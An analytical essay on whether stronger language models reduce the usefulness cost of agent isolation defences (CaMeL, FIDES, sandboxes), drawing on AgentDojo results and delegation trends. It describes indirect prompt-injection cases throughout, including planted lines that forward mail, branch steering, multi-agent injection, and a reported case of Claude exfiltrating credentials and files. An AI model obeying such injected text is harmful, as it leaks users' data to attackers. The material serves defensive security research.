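# Do more capable models shrink or widen the usefulness cost of agent isolation?

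## What agent isolation is and how its cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a file store or a web browser, which it can use on someone's behalf. Agent isolation is a family of security designs in which software outside the model limits what untrusted text can influence, or what the agent can reach. These limits hold however the model behaves. The designs exist because strangers can put instructions in the material that agents read. An isolated agent fails at some tasks that the same model would finish without restrictions, and this loss is the usefulness cost of isolation. It is not obvious whether that cost shrinks or grows as models improve.

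An ordinary agent works in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. If a user asks the agent to summarise the notes of a meeting and email the summary to a colleague, Dana, a program sends the model that request and a list of tools. The model responds with a call to the tool that opens the notes. The program runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. By the time the model writes the email to Dana, the user's request and the full text of the notes are in one string. Language models have no formal way to tell the instructions in such a string from the data, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out.

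Now suppose someone with access to the notes has added a line telling the assistant to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model does so, the line has worked as a prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. This injection is indirect because the text is in content the agent reads, not in the user's message. The attacker needs no password because the assistant already has permission to read and send mail.

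Developers can train a model to ignore such lines or put a filter in front of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) classes both as heuristics, which make attacks harder but don't rule them out. The paper's own designs follow the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

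### Fixing the plan before reading

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted content. The request above needs only two actions, opening the notes and emailing Dana, and nothing in the notes can add a third because the agent reads them after the plan is fixed. But the model still writes the body of the email after reading the notes, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, for an almost identical task, that an injection could make the body say anything.

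A stricter version, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner chooses actions and never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and cannot call tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, and a piece of ordinary software looks up the value when a tool needs it. In the most developed form the planner writes a short program:

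```
notes = drive.read("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the decisions", notes)
email.send(to="dana@company.com", body=summary)
```

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. Here it means that untrusted content cannot add actions to those the planner wrote. No line of this program forwards the mailbox, so an attacker cannot make the program forward it, even with complete control of the quarantined model.

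An attacker can still do a good deal of harm through the quarantined model. It may write a false summary, which Dana will receive under the user's name, or it may leak confidential data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models these agents mathematically and lets the attacker choose the corrupted answer based on everything passed along with the query, including secrets. If the planner had asked for one summary of both the notes and a confidential budget, an injected line in the notes could have put budget figures into the email.

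Plans can also contain branches. Suppose the user also asks the assistant to cancel the room if the notes show that the next meeting has moved. The planner writes both outcomes into the program, and the quarantined model answers yes or no. Anyone who can write "moved to Friday" in the notes can then get the room cancelled. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because the cancellation was already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named such attacks branch steering in their study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans have many more branches.

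The guarantee also covers only a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own planner and quarantined model: an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the request as trusted user input, so it followed the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a separate channel for data, which keeps text from tools out of instructions.

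### Checking where each value came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds capability tracking to the two-model design by recording where each value came from and who may receive it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism and extends it. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program, keeps the records and makes the tool calls. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the tool, the arguments and their records and returns "allow" or "deny".

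In the running example, the notes might be labeled with the shared drive as their source and the people with access to the file as their permitted readers. The summary depends on the notes, so a policy on outgoing email can check whether Dana is a permitted reader and block the message if she isn't. Her address is not a problem, because the user typed it.

A problem arises when the user asks the assistant to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting. The quarantined model must then find the address in the notes, where an attacker could have put a different one. A policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the call, even if nobody has tampered with the notes. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a plan looks up Bob's address in a channel's messages and then writes to him. Their rule against untrusted recipients blocks the plan even with no attacker present.

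CaMeL can therefore fail a task in two ways. A policy may block a program that would have worked, or the planner may write a program that doesn't work. The second happens partly because the planner has to write code to parse a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to every tool description to get reasonable performance. Nikolaou and colleagues counted both kinds of failure on 97 benchmark tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Under both CaMeL and their extension of it, 22 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and policies blocked another 17. Some of the 22 might have failed even without isolation, but the experiment had no unprotected agent for comparison. A stronger planner can fix a bad program, but a policy that forbids a recipient taken from the notes applies whichever model writes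 the plan.

### Planning one step at a time

In FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner waits for the result of each action before choosing the next, instead of planning every step in advance. FIDES keeps the planner safe by hiding some results from it. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Combining data combines the labels, so text drawn from one file that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read is open only to B and C. The planner sees a tool result directly unless it would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, in which case FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

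The planner asks for the meeting notes and gets back a name that stands for them. It has the quarantined model summarise the notes, gets a second name for the summary, and uses that name to send the summary to Dana. A policy can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context but allow the message body to be untrusted. An agent that used the same labels but hid nothing would halt at the last step, because it would have read the notes directly and nothing it produced afterwards would count as trusted.

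The planner can also request an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and FIDES records the form in the label. A policy may let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text because an attacker can influence only one bit through it. The assistant can then learn whether the meeting moved and plan accordingly, but the attacker still controls that answer.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers secret data that flows directly into something an attacker can see. An attacker who watches which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about the data behind those choices. They accept that leak because preventing it would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything secret.

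Repeated planning also uses far more computation. When Foerster and colleagues adapted both systems to computer use, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

Both designs struggle when the untrusted content itself determines what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. They define the boundary precisely. Let S(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data are *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(*d*) for every possible *d*, that is, if

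⋂ S(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d*.

The meeting summary meets this condition because the same calls work whatever the notes contain, as long as the agent passes the summary along by name. The to-do list fails it because it is a data-dependent task, meaning that the agent can learn which steps are necessary only after reading untrusted content.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

With containment, the model still reads the notes and may well be fooled by them, but a boundary around the agent limits the damage. The boundary can be a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a program may use, or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Both are usually combined with network rules that list the destinations the agent may contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May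 2026, describes how the company uses all of these with its Claude models.

For the meeting assistant, the virtual machine might contain only the notes folder and allow connections only to the mail service. Either restriction would stop an injected instruction to upload the user's saved passwords to a website, since the machine doesn't have the passwords and can't connect to the website.

This protection does not depend on who gave the instruction. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. File boundaries and network limits would have stopped the theft. A planner with a quarantined model would not have, because it treats the user's message as trusted and would have included the theft in its plan.

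Containment doesn't stop attacks that use the channels it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of email: if the sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injection can send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The attack hidden in the meeting notes works this way, and neither the virtual machine nor the network rules described above would catch it. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The network rules had to allow Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot run without them. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at that approved address. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It now runs a proxy that rejects any request without the virtual machine's own session token.

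A boundary's settings also affect how much it excludes. According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox in Anthropic's coding agent is off by default. When the user turns it on, it lets shell commands write only to the working directory and a few other places, and it starts with no approved network hosts. Those commands can still read most of the machine, including files that hold credentials, and the agent's built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox.

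Containment reduces an agent's ambient access, which is its standing permission to use files, accounts, networks and tools whether or not the current step needs them. This also makes some tasks impossible. For example, the Claude chat service runs code in a temporary container that keeps no workspace between sessions and has no access to the user's own files. Anthropic acknowledges that this tightly limits what Claude can do there, as well as the possible harm.

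### Measuring the cost

A security guarantee does not measure how many tasks an agent can still complete. Dongol analyses a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, and proves that injections then leak nothing new, under stated assumptions about how the model obeys instructions. Under that rule, a meeting assistant could not email Dana after reading the notes. A monitor that refused every tool call would trivially satisfy Dongol's definition, so researchers have to measure task completion separately.

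Most work on these designs measures the usefulness cost with AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings with 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Each task takes between one and 18 tool calls. AgentDojo places attack texts where an outsider could plausibly have written them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that they appear inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same setting. The first version had 629 such pairs. The version Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 949, because the number of attacker's goals in the workspace rose from six to 14.

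Fixed code decides whether a task or an attack succeeded, by inspecting the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge as well. They report three measures:

- Success without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no injection is present.
- Success under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and causes none of the attacker's side effects.
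- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out.

An agent can have a low attack success rate and still be vulnerable. A weak model may obey an injection but fail to complete the attacker's task, which counts as a failed attack. The rate also depends on which attacks are tried. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to accommodate adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises based on the target's behavior, but many evaluations use a fixed list of attack texts.

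The usefulness cost of isolation comes from success without attack, measured twice with the same model and tasks. Call the result without isolation *U* and the result with isolation *V*. The utility gap is *U* − *V*, in percentage points. Retention is *V* / *U*, the fraction of the original success that survives. They sound like two ways of stating one fact, and for a single model they are. Across models they can point in opposite directions, as two invented models show:

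| Model | Without isolation | With isolation | Utility gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 67% |
| Strong | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 83% |

The cost of isolation has shrunk when measured by retention but grown by half when measured by the utility gap, which equals *U* × (1 − retention). The strong model loses a smaller fraction of its successes than the weak one, one sixth against one third, but it has three times as many to lose. A model that completes only 5% of tasks cannot lose more than five percentage points, so a very weak model will always have a small gap.

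The right measure depends on the decision. The gap is the natural measure for someone deciding whether to isolate a given model, who would lose 10 tasks in every hundred with the weak model and 15 with the strong one. Retention suits a developer who wants to know how much of a model's ability a design preserves. A business that pays for each failure might prefer to count failures, which isolation raises from 70 to 80 per hundred tasks with the weak model and from 10 to 25 with the strong one.

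Published figures don't all use the same definition, so they can't always be compared directly. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the change in percentage points, while Foerster and colleagues' main figure is the share of performance retained. Both ran CaMeL without its data policies, so their figures include the loss from planning without seeing untrusted data but not the loss from tasks that a policy would have blocked. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o with policies enforced, and did 6.3% worse than a basic planner when policies were off for both. Neither figure is a utility gap as defined here, because that would compare FIDES under its policies with an agent under none.

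AgentDojo is also small, so each task accounts for about one percentage point of the success rate. For most of the models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, the 95% confidence interval on that rate extended eight or nine points in each direction. A difference of a few points between two models' gaps could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark gives every model the same 97 tasks, so it is good at tracking whether capability changes the gap on a given task. A better planner might anticipate more of what it cannot see and write a program that works. Capability may also change the average gap by changing the mix of tasks, because people give a stronger agent different work. It may also change the need for isolation. If a model reliably ignored injected instructions by itself, its users could leave isolation off and lose no usefulness, however wide the gap was.

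## The case that better planners shrink the cost

An isolated planner has to write its whole plan before it sees any tool output. It writes code based on a guess about what each tool will return, and it can't revise the code if the guess is wrong. On this view, most of its failures come from poor foresight or poor programming. Language models keep getting better at both, so the loss of usefulness from isolation is largely due to weak models and will shrink as they improve, without any change to the security design.

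Two groups that build isolated agents expect isolation to reduce usefulness less as planners improve. Foerster and colleagues, whose planner writes a complete plan for operating a computer before any model looks at the screen, conclude that better reasoning models will probably raise "the utility of single-shot secure planning". Peters-Gill and colleagues consider CaMeL "likely to incur lower utility costs" as models get better at planning and generating code. The two groups are not independent, since Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is an author of both papers.

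### What a planner must do blind

The planner must know the structure of each tool's output in advance, such as whether a search returns one message or a list, which field holds the sender's address, and whether a date arrives as text. Documentation can supply much of this. Peters-Gill and colleagues added output formats to their tool descriptions, which they regard as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. When documentation is missing, a planner can also have the quarantined model parse the output. In one of their logs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this three times in a single program, to extract a name, an email address and a message from text that it could not inspect.

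Predicting the course of a task is harder. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a defence in which an agent predicts its next action, so that software can compare the prediction with what the agent then does. Even one step ahead, the agent predicts only the names of likely tools, because the arguments depend heavily on what the current action returns. A plan-then-execute planner has to decide where every argument for every step will come from before the first tool runs.

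The planner also has to prepare for things going wrong. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks contained 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on average. Their own plans for operating a computer contained 41.1 and 39.7, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Weaker planners left such fallbacks out. When they tried nine models as the planner on the same 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the runner-up, Grok-4, solved 10. Seventeen tasks are too few to rank the models finely, but the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model that read the screen. Three very different screen-reading models solved between 65% and 68% of a set of 60 tasks, given five attempts at each.

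A log from Peters-Gill and colleagues gives an example of good preparation. The user wanted to know which sensors on an industrial chiller might reveal an overheating compressor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to get the list of sensors from one agent and pass it to a second, which could match sensors to faults. If the second agent returned an error, the plan was to repeat the question without the list. The second agent's planner, also Fable 5, prepared for one specific error, that the list was badly formatted, by writing code to clean the list and try again.

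A fallback can be a bad guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one program that would send "Welcome to the team" if it could not read the message it was supposed to send.

The planner must also ask the quarantined model good questions, because that model has no information about the task beyond what the planner provides. If a question is vague, the answer will be too, and the planner will not see it in time to ask again. It helps to request a typed answer, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, partly because a typed answer is less likely to crash the program. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the quarantined model reads some emails and picks one of three responses: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. The planners in Peters-Gill and colleagues' logs often included a yes-or-no field for whether the text held enough information, so the quarantined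 model could report that it didn't instead of making up an answer.

Finally, the planner has to find a route that the security policy permits. Costa and colleagues describe a Slack task in which GPT-4o requested a list of all channels, although the user had already named the right one. The list needlessly brought untrusted text into the planner's context, and the task failed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gave their planner the policies so that it could avoid such detours. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, the system returns the offending path to the planner for repair. This feedback is safe because it comes from the program itself, before the agent has read anything.

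### Paying an invoice blind

Suppose a user says, "Pay Alder Print's latest invoice on the day it's due, unless it comes to more than €2,000." The planner knows the supplier and the limit. It doesn't know the currency, the due date or whether the invoice is in the email or attached to it. Suppose also that the bank tool's policy requires a trusted recipient, such as one from the user's saved payees, but accepts an amount taken from an invoice. A weak planner might write this:

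```
email   = mail.search("Alder Print invoice")[0]
amount  = quarantined_model("How much is it?", email.body)
due     = quarantined_model("When is it due?", email.body)
account = quarantined_model("Which account?", email.body)
if number(amount) <= 2000:
    bank.pay(account, amount, "EUR", due)
```

The email contains only the words "Invoice attached", and the amount, 15,000 Swedish kronor due within 30 days, is in the attachment. The quarantined model received only the email, so it outputs a sentence saying it can't find an amount. The program crashes when it tries to convert that sentence into a number.

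The plan would have failed even if the invoice had been in the body of the email. The program would have compared 15,000 kronor with 2,000 euros without converting them, and skipped a payment well within the limit. The bank could not have used "within 30 days" as a date. The policy would have blocked the payment anyway, because the account number came from the invoice.

A stronger planner might write the program below. The comments mark what each part depends on.

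```
payee = bank.saved_payee("Alder Print")            # documentation
mails = mail.search("Alder Print invoice")         # documentation
if not payee or not mails:                         # foresight
    stop("No saved payee, or no invoice.")

bill = quarantined_model(                          # quarantined model
    "Find the total to pay, including tax, and "   # foresight
    "the due date. If the invoice gives a period, "
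    "count from the invoice date.",
    [mails[0].body, mails[0].attachments],         # documentation
    answer = {complete: yes/no, amount: number,    # foresight
              currency: code, due: date})
if not bill.complete:                              # foresight
    stop("The invoice lacks an amount or a date.")

euros = bank.convert(bill.amount,                  # documentation
                     bill.currency, "EUR")
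if euros > 2000:
    stop("The invoice is over your limit.")
bank.pay(payee, bill.amount, bill.currency,        # documentation
         max(bill.due, today()))                   # foresight
```

The lines marked "documentation" work only if the tool descriptions specify that the search puts the newest message first, that attachments arrive as readable text and that the bank can convert currencies. The lines marked "foresight" handle cases the planner has to imagine, such as a missing payee, a payment period instead of a date, or an overdue invoice. Only one call uses the quarantined model, but the rest of the program relies on its answer. If the model reports the subtotal instead of the total, no later line will catch the mistake.

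An ordinary agent would need very little of this foresight. It would open the email, see the attachment, open it, notice the kronor and look for a way to convert them.

A more capable model would write better foresight lines and ask a better question. It would probably also read the invoice more accurately, since developers often use one model in both roles, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did. But it would not help under a stricter policy. One example rule in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. Under that rule, both programs would stop at the payment, as would any other program that took the amount from the invoice.

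### Which failures a better model can remove

Costa and colleagues give a way to draw this line exactly. They set aside the limits of any real model and ask whether an agent could complete a task if an oracle chose every action. As before, S(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task for stored data *d*. Let R(*M*, *d*) be the sequence that an isolated agent carries out when model *M* does the planning. The task is within the design's reach if there is some *M* such that

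R(*M*, *d*) ∈ S(*d*) for every possible *d*.

If no model satisfies this, better planning can't guarantee success, and only a change to the design or the policy can. If some model does, the failures are removable in principle.

Program crashes, missing branches and badly phrased questions are all removable costs. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw another removable failure several times in multi-agent tasks. An agent could not find data for the period the user had asked about, so it returned data for a nearby period. The program that requested the data, which the planner had written beforehand, kept running without checking the dates. One extra line to compare them would have caught the substitution.

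Some of these failures come from inconsistency more than inability. Peters-Gill and colleagues print two programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same task, under slightly different versions of CaMeL. The user wanted the agent to look at two people's websites, invite one of them, Dora, to Slack, and send both of them feedback. In one program, the model wrongly guessed Dora's email address from the name of her website. In the other, it had the quarantined model extract the address from the page and added a fallback in case there wasn't one. But the second program also contained the finished feedback, written before the agent had opened either site. It praised Dora's "clean design" and informative content, although her page contained only an email address and a sentence saying whose website it was.

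A better model can't remove two kinds of failure. In the first, the task needs an action that the planner can learn about only from untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. Suppose Alder Print writes on its invoice that it now takes payment only through a new website, where customers must register and enter a code from their last delivery note. A good planner might anticipate a payment website, but it can't write a branch for every procedure that a supplier might invent. Branches help when the planner can list the alternatives in advance, such as whether or not an email contains a meeting request.

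In the second kind, the policy forbids the flow of information that the task needs. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. As Costa and colleagues intended, FIDES blocks the transfers or changes to personal details that those instructions call for. Kolluri and colleagues observe that even an all-knowing planner would need a person's approval to finish some tasks under such policies.

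A task can sometimes still be completed after a program for it is blocked. The plan that broke the rule against untrusted recipients by taking Bob's address from a channel's messages might pass if it took the address from a trusted company directory. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 17 blocked tasks out of 97 with repairs for policy violations switched off, so the count doesn't show how many of the 17 had a permitted alternative.

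Whether tasks fail because of bad plans or because policies block them varies with the type of work. In Nikolaou and colleagues' experiment, 10 of the 20 travel tasks failed under both systems because of a bad plan, and policies blocked none under both. Of the 16 banking tasks, 2 failed because of the plan and policies blocked 6. FIDES shows a similar pattern despite its different design. Its policies rarely interfered with travel tasks, but GPT-4o handled the hidden variables clumsily. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, the completion rate for travel rose from 41% to 68%. They also inspected every task that GPT-4o failed and found that the policies had worked as intended in most cases, with banking as their main example. A better planner should therefore help a travel assistant much more than one that handles payments,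 at least under policies like these.

Benchmarks can give agents credit for guessing. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted invented website feedback as a completed task. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. GPT-4o changed the password because one payment was large, without reading the untrusted description, and AgentDojo scored this as a success. A higher score for an isolated agent may therefore partly reflect better guesses about text it never read.

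### Why the isolated agent might gain more

However, a stronger model also improves the agent without isolation, so the utility gap narrows only if the isolated agent gains more percentage points.

There is good reason to expect better planners to shrink the usefulness cost of isolation. An unisolated agent can see and repair many of its mistakes, so it benefits less from a model that makes fewer of them. An isolated agent plans without seeing the results, so it can't recover from a mistake it hasn't prepared for. Suppose a task rests on *n* assumptions, each wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The isolated agent fails if any assumption is wrong, so it succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The unisolated agent makes the same assumptions but notices and repairs four out of five errors, so it succeeds with probability (1 − *e*/5)ⁿ. The table gives the results for a short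 task and a long one.

| Chance that an assumption is wrong | Assumptions in the task | Without isolation | With isolation | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 90% | 59% | 31 points |
| 2% | 5 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| 0.2% | 5 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| 10% | 45 | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| 2% | 45 | 83% | 40% | 43 points |
| 0.2% | 45 | 98% | 91% | 7 points |

On the short task, the gap shrinks quickly. On the long task, it first widens slightly because the unisolated agent becomes useful first, and then it shrinks. Real plans tolerate more errors than this, since fallbacks can handle some wrong assumptions and a better planner writes more fallbacks. But for any task of fixed length that a blind planner could in principle complete, the gap closes if errors become rare enough.

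Kolluri and colleagues found that a stronger model helped their isolated agent but made almost no difference to an unprotected one. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the unprotected agent's success rate on AgentDojo stayed at about 72%, while the isolated agent, whose planner knows the security policies, rose from 42.5% to 72.7% without human approvals. FIDES, whose planner doesn't know the policies, rose only from 50.3% to 57.1%, so the stronger model by itself did not close the gap with the unprotected agent.

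None of this helps with tasks that no blind planner can complete. On these tasks, the isolated agent's success rate stays near zero while the unisolated agent's improves, so this part of the gap grows with capability. Suppose one task in five is of this kind. These tasks add 10 percentage points to the overall gap if the unisolated agent completes half of them, and 19 if a better model completes 95%.

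## The case that more capable agents take on work isolation cannot serve

That calculation held the share of such tasks at one in five. Benchmarks also keep the share fixed, but people give agents more of these tasks as the agents become more capable. Someone whose agent can reliably pay one invoice will soon ask it to handle all of them.

Suppose Alder Print's customer gets a much better agent and tells it, "Take over our supplier bills. Pay what we owe, sort out anything that looks wrong, and see if we can spend less on printing." The agent opens the invoices and finds that Alder has charged twice for one job. To prove it, the agent needs the delivery note, which could be in the warehouse system or in a colleague's mailbox. Alder then offers a credit if the customer fills in a form on its website. To cut printing costs, the agent has to find other printers and request a quote from each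 in whatever way that printer accepts. Nobody could have listed these actions and accounts before the agent opened the first invoice.

On this view, isolation costs more as models improve because users hand over more work of this kind. The argument has four steps:

1. A more capable agent makes delegation more valuable, so people delegate bigger jobs.
2. Bigger jobs come with looser instructions. The user names a result and leaves the method to the agent.
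3. A loosely specified job needs actions and access that nobody can list before the work starts.
4. A boundary fixed in advance therefore excludes a growing share of what users want.

### Signs that people hand over more

The clearest evidence that users are giving agents bigger jobs comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

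The kind of work has changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, including deployment and monitoring, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. Anthropic's estimate of what the average session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%.

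*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents accept vague instructions, so users who hand over a task also hand over much of the authority over how to do it. Some products hardly need an instruction. According to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026), Claude Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic previewed in October 2026, "comes to you with what needs your attention". A plan-then-execute planner would have little to work from, because what needs attention depends on which messages arrive and what they contain.

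The third step conflicts with least privilege, the old computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an agent may need new permissions as its work reveals new subgoals. This happens in practice. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when Claude Code stopped work without being interrupted by the user, it did so to request missing credentials or access in 12% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in another 13%.

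Developers can avoid such stops by granting broad access at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as tempting because agents' value comes from their flexibility. Users are tempted too. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, resolved not to give Codex full access but gave in after two hours.

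### How the total can rise while every gap falls

The delegation argument can be true even if better planners shrink the cost of isolation on every kind of task. The total cost depends on the mix. If *s*ₖ is the share of tasks of kind *k*, and *g*ₖ is the utility gap on that kind, then

total cost = Σ *s*ₖ × *g*ₖ, summed over all kinds of task.

The table applies this to two invented models. Plannable tasks are those whose steps a planner can write in advance, and open-ended tasks consist mostly of data-dependent work.

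| Model | Plannable share | Gap | Open-ended share | Gap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 90% | 20 points | 10% | 60 points | 24 points |
| Stronger | 40% | 8 points | 60% | 50 points | 33.2 points |

The weaker model's total is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 points, and the stronger model's is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 50 = 33.2. The gap shrank on both kinds of work, but the total rose by more than a third because users moved toward the kind with the larger gap.

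If users had given the stronger model the old mix of tasks, its total loss from isolation would have been 12.2 points, about half the weaker model's 24. A benchmark with a fixed task list would show this halving but not the rise caused by the change in tasks. With the stronger model's gaps, the total loss exceeds 24 points only when open-ended work makes up more than about 38% of the mix.

The example assumes that the gap on open-ended tasks falls as well. If that gap grows instead, as it would for tasks that no blind planner can complete, the total will rise further. The result also depends on whether the shares are measured in tasks or in working hours. Counting tasks gives a five-minute lookup the same weight as a day's work, so if the longest jobs tend to be open-ended, using hours would give a higher total.

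### What the secure designs give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving *arbitrary* tasks". They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They expect gains in capability and attack detection to make such agents safer only heuristically. They advise building agents for particular applications.

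This supports part of the delegation argument. It implies that a secure agent will always have to turn down some work, but leaves open how much and whether the amount will grow. An agent that cannot do arbitrary tasks might still do nearly everything its users ask. The paper's ten case studies assess each design by reasoning, without measuring how many tasks it completes.

The case studies do suggest which agents isolation makes less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan in most uses, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions to take. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can write a query and chart the results but can't read the results and try another query if they don't answer the question. The safest design for a coding agent shows it other people's software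 only as a formal list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent never sees a written explanation or an example.

Coding is also where people use agents most. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API. The largest losses in the case studies therefore affect the most common use, at least where the code or documentation comes from strangers.

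Even the email assistant's tasks are close to the limit of what isolation can serve. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks it to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. A planner can handle this with a fixed sequence of extracting the question, searching the mailbox and writing the reply. That sequence no longer works if the sender also wants the user to correct an entry in a shared spreadsheet, though the user's instruction might be "Deal with this email" in both cases.

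### Bigger jobs that stay within the boundary

A job can leave a lot to the agent's judgment without requiring much access. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided when producing different kinds of output. Translations and calculations scored lowest, and apps, websites, games and presentations scored among the highest. Someone who asks for a game leaves many choices to the agent, but nearly all of them concern the game itself, so the agent can make them in a sealed environment with one folder. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude Cowork already runs tasks in a temporary environment on the company's servers, cut off from the user's home or work network.

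The change in Claude Code's work is similarly ambiguous. More sessions now involve operating live software, where the next step often depends on what a log contains and the agent needs access to real systems. This fits the delegation argument. But debugging also depends heavily on intermediate results, since the agent uses each error message to decide what to try next, and debugging's share of sessions fell by 14 percentage points. Much of the growth was in writing and data analysis, which may need only the user's own files. The figures don't separate out sessions whose steps a planner could have listed in advance, so they can't show whether the share of data-dependent work rose.

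Longer jobs also don't have to come with vaguer instructions. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precisely the user gave directions. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. In these sessions, the users who gave the agent the most to do at once also tended to be the most precise.

### Splitting a large job

The parts of a large job may be plannable even if the whole is open-ended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design for such jobs called map-reduce. For example, an agent asked to tidy a downloads folder sends each file to its own quarantined model, which must answer with one category from a fixed list. The main agent then moves the files without reading them, so a malicious file can affect only its own destination.

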